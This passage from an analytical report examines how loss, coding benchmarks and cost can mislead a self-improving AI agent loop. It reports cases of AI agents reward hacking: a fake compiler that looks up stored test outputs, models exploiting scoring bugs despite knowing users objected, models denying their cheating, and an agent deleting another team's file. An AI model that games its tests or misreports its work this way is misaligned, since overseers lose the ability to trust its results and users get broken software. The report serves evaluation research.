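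The time limit makes very different candidates comparable. Without it, an agent could lower the loss by adding layers and training for longer, so a lower loss would be weak evidence of a better change. But the limit favours changes that lower the loss early. Suppose one recipe has a loss of 1.00 + 0.10/t and another has 0.90 + 0.30/t, where t is the training time in units of five minutes. After five minutes the first recipe leads, with 1.10 against 1.20. After ten minutes the two are level, and after an hour the second is ahead, with 0.925 against 1.008. The loop would discard the second recipe, even though it is better for long runs. The limit also favours small models, because they complete more training steps in five minutes. The ranking depends on the hardware too, so an edit that lowers the loss on one GPU can raise it on a slower one.

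Some of the gains have proved useful beyond the five-minute runs. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, mentions speed-ups that autoresearch found in nanochat, Karpathy's code for training a small chat model. METR classes them as anecdotes about autonomous contributions. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *AI4AI-Bench*, citing a controlled comparison in which the agent's edits behaved like hyperparameter search, the adjustment of numerical settings such as the learning rate, and performed worse than CMA-ES and TPE, two standard algorithms for that job. A five-minute test probably encourages such edits, because a better learning rate helps immediately and a new way of learning may need days of debugging first.

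Under the keep-or-revert rule, the agent keeps any edit that improves the score, no matter how small the improvement. But two runs of the same recipe can end with slightly different losses because training involves chance, and a longer validation text doesn't reduce this variation. If 100 edits in a row made no real difference, about four would still set a new record by luck, and the agent would commit them.

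Luck of this kind has already misled agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR had six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per run. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%.

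Whether a change this small counts as an improvement depends on the standard of proof. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the contest scored by the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28. The baseline script qualifies for the leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own check. The difference is 1.2%, about as large as the gains in training time that METR confirmed.

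Autoresearch also scores every candidate on the same validation text, so the winner scores best partly because it happens to fit that text well. Over one night of runs, the effect is small if the text is long. If each score has a standard error of 0.001 nats, the best of 100 equally good models would look about 0.0025 nats better than it is. In practice the difference would be smaller, because a difficult passage raises the loss of all candidates. Over thousands of runs the overestimate can grow, since the agent bases each edit on earlier scores. Developers then need fresh hidden text or a safe way to reuse the old text, though neither helps if the users' text is of a different kind.

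### Lower loss without a better model

Even a perfectly measured loss can be the wrong thing to select on. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), by Liu, Xie and colleagues, gave an early demonstration. They trained models on simplified data sets, for which they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. They then trained past that point, used larger models, or changed the training algorithm. The loss stayed at its minimum, so a gate that compares losses would score all these models equally, but they performed differently when adapted to other tasks. The better ones tended to sit in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss.

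The data sets were artificial, so loss might still be a good guide for ordinary models. Developers often train small models, plot their task scores against their pretraining losses, and extend the line to predict how a larger model will do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data of this kind and found that the scores, after the usual transformation, closely fit a straight line in only 39% of cases. In other cases, performance jumped suddenly, got worse as loss fell, or followed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could alter the trend completely.

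A large fall in loss usually comes with broadly better abilities, and task scores can depend on loss even when a straight line fits the relation poorly. But a self-modification loop chooses between candidates whose losses differ by perhaps 1%. The relation between loss and any particular task score is much less certain for such small differences than it is across models of very different sizes.

Developers also normally fine-tune a model after pretraining, for instance to follow instructions, and a lower pretraining loss can make fine-tuning go worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The paper's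 controlled experiments and theoretical analysis suggest that the weights become more sensitive to any later change as pretraining goes on, so fine-tuning damages more of what the model has learned.

The extra 0.7 trillion tokens of training would have passed any check based on pretraining loss. Springer and colleagues showed the harm for particular models and fine-tuning procedures, and it could begin at a different point for others. A developer can find that point only by fine-tuning the candidates and testing the results, which takes far more compute than measuring the loss.

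### A quick proxy and a hidden final test

AI4AI-Bench, which Chi and colleagues published in August 2026, separates the measure that guides the agent from the one that scores its work. An agent gets a research repository, a starting model and four hours on one B300 GPU to improve the repository's training algorithm. It can check a quick proxy metric as often as it likes. When the time is up, the evaluators keep only the code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a final metric that the agent could never query. They do the same with the repository's original code, so the two results differ only because of the agent's edits and random variation between runs.

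The ten tasks use different metrics, so Chi and colleagues converted each result to a common scale, on which 0 represents an uninformative model, 0.1 the result of the repository's own algorithm and 1 the best possible value. They tested 29 configurations of six systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on all ten tasks. The average score was 0.166. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, including 19 that produced no usable model and 105 that produced a worse model than the unmodified code did.

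A model can score below the repository's algorithm without being worse than the starting model. In one task, a language model learns to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The starting model solved 60 of 512 boards, and training with the repository's algorithm raised this to 87. Of the 23 usable models that the agents' code produced, six solved fewer than 87 boards. Four of those six solved fewer than 60, including one that solved none. Five of the 23 solved every board. The most successful submissions replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated boards, labelled each step with the optimal move, and trained the model on those moves.

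Chi and colleagues' results for each task show how often the finished model beat the one from the repository's algorithm, but the paper does not report how often a gain on the proxy carried over to the final metric. The counts below exclude attempts that produced no usable model and treat ties in the published figures as no improvement.

| Task | Quick proxy | Final metric | Models that beat the repository's algorithm |
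|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging image models | Accuracy on 2,000 images | Accuracy on 10,000 images | 28 of 28 |
| Pruning a language model | Perplexity on validation text | Perplexity on test text from the same collection | 27 of 28 |
| Playing Sokoban | Share of boards solved in four public sets | Share solved of 512 hidden boards | 17 of 23 |
| Generating molecules | Rates of valid, unique and novel molecules, multiplied | Loss on test molecules | 11 of 25 |
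| Training a reward model | 512 preference pairs | 2,985 pairs, including those 512 | 8 of 29 |
| Distilling a larger model's maths skills into a smaller one | MATH-500 problems | Problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 | 5 of 25 |
| Fine-tuning a coding model | Public score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems | Score on 175 LiveCodeBench problems | 2 of 28 |

Agents did best on two tasks whose proxy and final metric are nearly the same measurement, but a close match did not guarantee success. They did worst on fine-tuning the coding model, where both measures come from LiveCodeBench, and next worst on distillation, where the two are different benchmarks. The tasks also differ in how easy the repository's algorithm is to beat, so the last column is not a transfer rate. The original pruning method, for example, does no training after removing weights, so an agent can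 beat it just by adding a round of training. In the reward-model task, the proxy is part of the final test, yet most submissions failed to beat the repository's algorithm. With 512 pairs and about 75% correct answers, a proxy score has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The best final improvement was 2.2 points and most of the others were below 1, so the proxy was too coarse for agents to tell which of their changes helped.

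Pruning is the task closest to autoresearch, because its proxy and final metric are both forms of loss. The choice of units can exaggerate a gain in this task. One submission cut perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, which is 71% of the way to a perfect score of 1. In nats, the loss fell from 3.98 to 2.79, which is 30% of the way to zero. The improvement was large in either unit. But the final metric covers only text from one collection, so a developer can't conclude from even a clear win that the pruned model answers questions or writes code any better.

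A separate language model also sorted the submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 altered only aspects of the run, such as its length, hyperparameters or checkpoints, and scored 0.126 on average. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example through a new loss function or different data, and scored 0.226 on average. Chi and colleagues caution that stronger systems make such changes more often, so part of the difference may come from the systems themselves.

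Epoch AI, a research institute, has also examined whether AI can automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from its InnovationEval.

### What a difference in loss can decide

Loss comparisons are most reliable when the candidates are similar in size and design, have trained on similar data, and will go through the same fine-tuning. The test text should resemble the text the model will process in use, and the difference in loss should be larger than the variation between repeated runs. If these conditions hold and a change to the optimiser lowers the loss at the full training length, the change is very likely a real improvement in training. The same fall in loss is weaker evidence of improvement if it comes from new training data, which may just resemble the validation text more closely. Measuring loss in bits per byte makes models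 with different vocabularies comparable, but the conditions above still apply.

Loss is unsuitable for judging how a model behaves. It measures how accurately the model predicts each next token in text that people wrote. The model never acts on its own output during this calculation, so loss doesn't measure whether the model recovers from its own mistakes in a long task or stops when a user tells it to. People also write falsehoods and insults, and a model that predicts these more accurately has a lower loss.

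Serious faults can be too rare to have much effect on average loss. Suppose a candidate behaves badly in a situation that accounts for one token in 100,000. If its loss on those tokens is 5 nats higher than the incumbent's, it gives the right tokens about 1/150 of the probability that the incumbent does, but its average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats. An improvement of 0.0001 nats on all other text would more than offset this, so the candidate's average loss would be lower and the gate would accept it.

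## Benchmark scores and test suites

A benchmark measures whether the system finishes a task, which loss does not measure. Coding benchmarks decide this with a test suite, which runs the submitted code and checks the results. A task usually counts as solved only if every test passes.

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the only test checks that the list 3, 1, 2 gives 2. A correct function fails if the test calls it by a name the task never mentioned. An agent trained on the original solution may reproduce the name and pass. If the task does give the name, a function that sorts the list and returns the middle element passes too, though it is wrong for lists of even length. So a score can mislead because a test is wrong, because the answer was in the training data, or because the tests cover too little. A test that no candidate can pass makes the score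 coarser but does not change the ranking. Leaked answers and thin coverage are worse for a self-modification loop, because they can put a poor candidate above a good one.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI chose in 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems from the set that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

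In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem, from the code checker Pylint, has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a valid solution that uses a different one fails at the import. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One of these problems, from the algebra library SymPy, came from a change that fixed three bugs. The tests check all three fixes, but the description covers only one.

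About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score had just risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the 362 unaudited problems, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model had failed, which is where overly strict tests turn up. For the same reason, the audit would have missed most overly lenient tests.

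Faults of this kind can also misdirect a loop that learns from failures. If the hidden tests reject a correct fix in the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 may suggest a change that addresses a weakness the agent doesn't have. For example, it might suggest having the agent guess which names the original programmers chose, which could raise the score without helping any user.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the advice in July 2026. Over eight months, the share of the benchmark's 731 public tasks that leading models solved had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks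 (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score at most 70% without passing any broken ones. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these probably had tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. On the other broken tasks, the model must have guessed what the tests required or already known it.

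### Answers the system has already seen

SWE-bench problems come from public code, which many companies use to train models. To test what models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per problem. Because GPT-5 had the reference solution, another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three tested models could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for some problems. For one problem, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both from the identification number alone.

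A model can pass a faulty test by using information it memorized in training. The tests for one Django problem require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The model also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The audit shows that models have memorized some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how much this raises their scores.

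When a loop changes only the harness, all candidates use the same model, so what the model has memorized raises their scores by similar amounts. But a harness that prompts the model to recall later versions of the project could score higher, and that gain would be useless to a company whose code has never been public.

Agents can also look answers up while they work. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that searched a project's version history for later versions of the code. It also cites tests by the company Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15% when they lost access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models copied solutions from version histories.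 This kind of leak affects a self-modification loop more than answers leaked into training data do, because it depends on the harness. A candidate that gains a web search tool may rise in the ranking only because it can look up answers. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that researchers at Berkeley reached top scores on several benchmarks without solving any tasks.

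### Visible gains and real ones

Thin test coverage is harder to notice than a wrong test because it doesn't make correct solutions fail. Researchers can measure it by keeping a second, more realistic score hidden from the agent, much as AI4AI-Bench does. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for large programs. It followed a smaller study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which used two existing benchmarks.

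The smaller study included 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which the agent has to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The hidden score was the training speed of a complete model that used the new kernel. Zhao and colleagues recorded reward hacking if the kernel ran faster than the original in isolation but the complete model trained no faster or failed to run.

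The other ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, which contains hard optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing. The agent saw its score on a limited set of test cases, and the hidden score came from the full set. Reward hacking on these tasks mostly means overfitting, where a program improves on the visible cases but not on the rest.

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked on every task three times, with 100 steps per run. At each step the agent proposed edits, ran the visible evaluation and chose which version to develop further. The visible score improved without the hidden one improving in 73.8% of kernel runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs. Without any countermeasure, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of such runs on kernels (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%), while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on kernels (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%). The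 models' order on ALE-Bench is uncertain because there were only ten problems.

The kernel figure probably overstates how often the agents did something wrong. Zhao and colleagues give examples of true exploits, such as kernels that switch off the gradients needed for training or work only for a few input sizes. But a run can also count as reward hacking when its kernel is sound. If an operation takes up 1% of training time, a kernel that doubles its speed makes training only about 0.5% faster, which ordinary variation between measurements can hide.

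Longer searches made the problem worse. On the kernel tasks, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the genuine improvements and that later steps increasingly select exploits.

They also tried a cheap remedy, which they call retrospection. The agent receives the history of its run, with the code changes and scores, and has to judge whether it is exploiting the benchmark. If it finds that it is, later prompts include the warning. The scores and the rule for selecting on them stay the same. Zhao and colleagues compared several triggers for this review:

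| When the agent reviews its run | Reward hacking, kernels | Reward hacking, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score gave the best result on kernels and the worst on ALE-Bench, possibly because an agent can recognise disabled gradients in its own code, whereas overfitting to a set of test cases doesn't show in any single line. This doesn't explain why reviewing 15% of the steps helps with kernels but reviewing 10% or 20% does not. A developer would have to measure the effect on each new task, which requires the hidden evaluation that self-review was supposed to make less necessary.

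Models' accounts of their own conduct are also unreliable. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models that had cheated named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time when asked, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Changing the agent itself may work better than asking it to reflect. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that reward hacking on a similar kernel test fell over successive versions of AIDE².

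### Features that work only one at a time

SpecBench asks agents to write 30 complete programs from scratch, including a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines and an operating system of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite in which each test covers one feature. For a database, separate tests cover selecting rows, joining tables, grouping and filtering groups. The hidden tests combine these features, as real queries do, and Zhao and colleagues designed them to require nothing beyond the specification. For a program c, they define the reward hacking gap as

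Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test the share of hidden tests.

Nearly all agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines, which means full marks on the visible tests and none on the hidden ones. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

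In one run, a search procedure called AIDE replaced a genuine compiler for the programming language C with a fake one, because the fake scored higher on the visible tests. AIDE develops the best-scoring version of a program further, and in this run OpenAI's Codex was the agent writing the versions. At one point Codex had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version, 2,900 lines long, compiled nothing. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table, so this version only had to recognise each program and look up its output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

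Zhao and colleagues ran each agent with AIDE, with an autoresearch-style rule that keeps the best version so far, and with a plain chain of revisions. None of the three closed the gap, which was between 43 and 48 points for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. More search steps did not reliably help either, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

Showing the agent better tests has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues expanded the visible suite with tests that combine features, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three of them. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely moved on several others.

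A C compiler that nobody had optimised for SpecBench also did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had written its 186,000 lines under human supervision, and it passed all of the more than 900 programs in an established compiler test suite. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the roughly 50 failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The suite that guided the compiler's development contains only valid programs, so the missing checks had never caused it to fail a test there.

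### Exploitation or incompetence

Zhao and colleagues treat this compiler as a case of reward hacking. That fits the definition used so far, which doesn't require intent to cheat. Nothing suggests that the model tried to fool anyone. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, features that worked separately failed when combined, or the program mishandled unusual cases.

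An agent can score higher on visible tests than on hidden ones without exploiting the tests. Suppose it builds a database in which every feature works alone, but any two features have a 5% chance of conflicting. A query that uses four features involves six pairs, so it works with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the visible tests check single features and the hidden tests combine four, the agent scores 100% on the visible tests and about 74% on the hidden ones, because of ordinary mistakes that it could not see. With a 1% chance of conflict, the gap is only 6 points. Better programmers should therefore have smaller gaps at the same visible score. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had larger gaps.

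Studies that count cheating directly don't find that pattern. AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each and, according to Help Net Security, found that stronger models cheated neither more nor less than weaker ones. NIST cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more. These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues because the gap in that study includes ordinary failure, which declines as models improve.

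Several kinds of evidence can distinguish code that exploits its tests from code that is merely wrong. The simplest is the code itself, since a table of stored test outputs is clearly deliberate. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking on programming problems where cheating is easy: hidden tests, checks for edited test files, and a language model that judges the solution. The language model judge worked very well in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

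Impossible tasks are another way to detect exploits. If the tests contradict the task description, an agent that follows the description can't pass, so a pass indicates an exploit. *ImpossibleBench*, the experiment that NIST cites, uses such tasks. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that a pass isn't always cheating, because an agent may conclude that the tests are broken, repair them and say that it did.

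It also matters whether the agent knew its behavior was unwanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code despite showing awareness that users didn't want this and rejecting such methods when asked. A model that had merely misunderstood the task would not respond this way.

Finally, a developer can show the agent the tests it fails. If it then repairs the program, it was only missing information, as may have happened with the SQL database. If it still can't pass them without cheating, the task is too hard for it.

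The cause of an inflated score matters for what the developer does next, but not for a single decision by a gate, because a fake compiler and a badly integrated database both get more credit than they deserve. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but it may exploit a flawed test just as readily. Phan and colleagues also note, citing earlier studies, that training that rewards small exploits can teach worse ones.

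### How to score a run in which the agent cheated

An evaluator that detects cheating still has to decide how to score the affected tasks. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves five honestly, cheats on four and fails one. Its score is 50% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure and 90% if it counts cheating as success. If the evaluator leaves out the four tasks, the score is five out of six, or 83%. Leaving them out favours an agent that cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve.

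When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours, and another way of treating cheating gave 71 hours. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher values extrapolate far beyond the longest task. At 11.3 hours, the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but at 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

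Scores on a cybersecurity benchmark changed less, though still a lot. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 runs by 22 models. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high.

A self-modification loop has to automatically apply a rule for scoring cheated runs. If its gate counts them as passes, the loop selects for cheating. Counting them as failures requires a detector, and the loop still rewards any cheating the detector misses.

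### Why two measures of cheating disagree

Two benchmarks from late 2026 try to measure directly how often agents cheat. CheatBench comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the Frontier Hazard Tracker from the security company Gray Swan. Their results for the same models differ considerably. The Gray Swan figures below are those that iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports:

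| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 47% on CheatBench, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker. This seems to be the largest difference between the two sources, but the newer model may simply cheat less.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each benchmark counts as cheating. In CheatBench, Phan and colleagues give the agent hard work that it is supposed to do alone, and plant a clue that leads to a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to work out a photograph's location from what the picture shows, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the clue, but trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

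Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. An agent could be careful with other people's files and still look at an answer key, or the reverse.

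CheatBench's rates also depend on its method of averaging, which gives ten categories equal weight. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% in five of them and 62% in mathematical research, where cheating means opening an archive with a claimed proof. Without that category, its average would be about 6% instead of 11%, close to Gray Swan's figure. In software engineering, CheatBench counts a task as cheated if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt, so an agent that cheats in 10% of attempts would be counted as cheating on 41% of tasks if it made five independent attempts at each. The sycophancy category measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's views, and doesn't count cheating.

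Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change how often models cheat. Most CheatBench tasks don't explicitly forbid cheating, on the grounds that an interviewer doesn't list every forbidden act either. Adding an explicit reminder to work honestly often lowered cheating rates substantially, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when the prompt told it to submit its own work. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues replaced one sentence so that the prompt asked the agent to show its ability against other players instead of asking it to beat the best chess programs. In cybersecurity tasks, Kouremetis found that the strictest prompt reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but that four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

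A developer who wants to know how often candidates cheat in a particular loop has to measure it there, with the loop's own prompts and tools. A published rate might still help compare models before the loop starts, but it would make a poor selection criterion. Phan and colleagues stress that a low CheatBench score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. Selecting for a low score could produce agents that avoid planted files and cheat elsewhere.

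## Cost and speed

A benchmark score doesn't include the cost of achieving it. Two agents may both solve half their tasks, even though one costs ten cents per task and the other five dollars. A self-modification loop can measure this difference easily, because recording cost and running time doesn't require a test suite or a judge. But "cheaper" has several meanings, and a candidate that is cheaper in one sense can be more expensive in another.

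### Four measures of cost

Providers charge for language models by the token. Multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens used gives the cost per attempt. Dividing that by the success rate gives the average cost per solved task, since a system that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p independent attempts on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes this ratio as a measure of efficiency.

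Suppose system A costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. System B costs $2 per million, uses 90,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.18 |
| Cost per solved task | $0.25 | $0.30 |
| Total cost per solved task, including unnoticed failures | $1.50 | $3.63 |

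B is five times cheaper per token and 10% cheaper per attempt, but 20% dearer per solved task. The last row adds the harm from failures that nobody notices. If c is the cost per attempt, u the share of failures that go unnoticed and h the loss from each of them, then

total cost per solved task = (c + (1 − p) × u × h) / p

The table assumes that half of all failures go unnoticed and that each unnoticed failure costs $10. At that rate, A produces one unnoticed failure for every eight tasks it solves, and B produces one for every three.

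A loop normally can't calculate the last row, because that row depends on failures the loop's tests missed. Weak tests also distort the row above, cost per solved task. If the tests pass half of all failures, A seems to succeed 90% of the time and B 80%, so their apparent costs per solved task are 22.2 and 22.5 cents. If the tests pass everything, the apparent cost per solved task is just the cost per attempt, which is lower for B.

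The assumption of independent attempts matters too, because a success rate of 80% could mean that A always solves eight tasks in ten and never solves the other two. *Cost-of-Pass* therefore calculates the ratio for each problem separately, and a problem that the system can't solve has an infinite cost.

A model's listed price is often a poor guide to its total cost. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on nine tasks. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total, by up to 28 times. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that a later version of the paper found this in about a third of 336 comparisons. The main reason is that some models use far more tokens to think than others. On tasks with many steps, extra turns and longer context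 also raise the cost.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put errors and delays into the same unit as the bill. Their cost of answering one query is

C + λ_L × L + λ_E × (1 if the answer is wrong, otherwise 0)

where C is the bill, L the delay, λ_L the price of a second's delay and λ_E the amount the user would pay to avoid one error. On hard competition maths, reasoning models were the better choice as soon as an error cost more than $0.01, provided that delay cost nothing. With delay priced at $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10. These thresholds belong to the models of early 2025. But Zellinger and Thomson's worked estimate for a wrong medical diagnosis is $333, based only on malpractice payouts, so for serious work the cost of mistakes can easily exceed the cost of running the model.

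### Prices that move while the loop runs

The market also changes what a system costs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used, to account for longer reasoning. The evidence is weakest for programming. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is a factor of 4.7, but its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen.

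Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because new records required larger models and more reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models that offered the best score for their price improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. The slowdown did not appear when the same analysis covered only the seven record-setting models, so its size is uncertain. Still, a loop that selects on score alone can raise the score by spending more, for instance by keeping a harness that calls the model ten times as often.

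*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the price per token of a given level of capability, which fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). The listed prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. The whole decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones but sold at similar prices. When Zhu excluded six benchmarks that showed signs of leaked answers, the estimated decline shrank to about 29% a year, with an interval that includes zero.

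None of this shows that completing a task became cheaper. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper, and every interval for the per-task trend now includes zero. The data include only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply it to all earlier months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to test it.

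A loop that uses one model throughout can compare dollar costs over several weeks, since that model's price will barely change. If candidates can switch to a newer model, most of a measured saving could come from the switch, but the gate would count it as a result of the candidate's other changes. Running the incumbent on the new model too would show how much of the saving comes from the model.

### What a system can leave out

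A candidate can become cheaper to run by doing the same work more efficiently or by doing less work, for example by skipping checks, keeping less context, calculating with lower numerical precision or reasoning in fewer steps.

Reducing reasoning is the obvious way to save money, because *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that it accounts for a median of 94.7% of the cost of the tokens reasoning models generate. Much of this reasoning is unnecessary. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several reasoning-effort settings. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such tasks in SWE-bench Pro rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it made about twice as many calls.

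Turning reasoning off can raise the total cost. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Each call had to process the growing history again, which cost more than skipping the reasoning saved.

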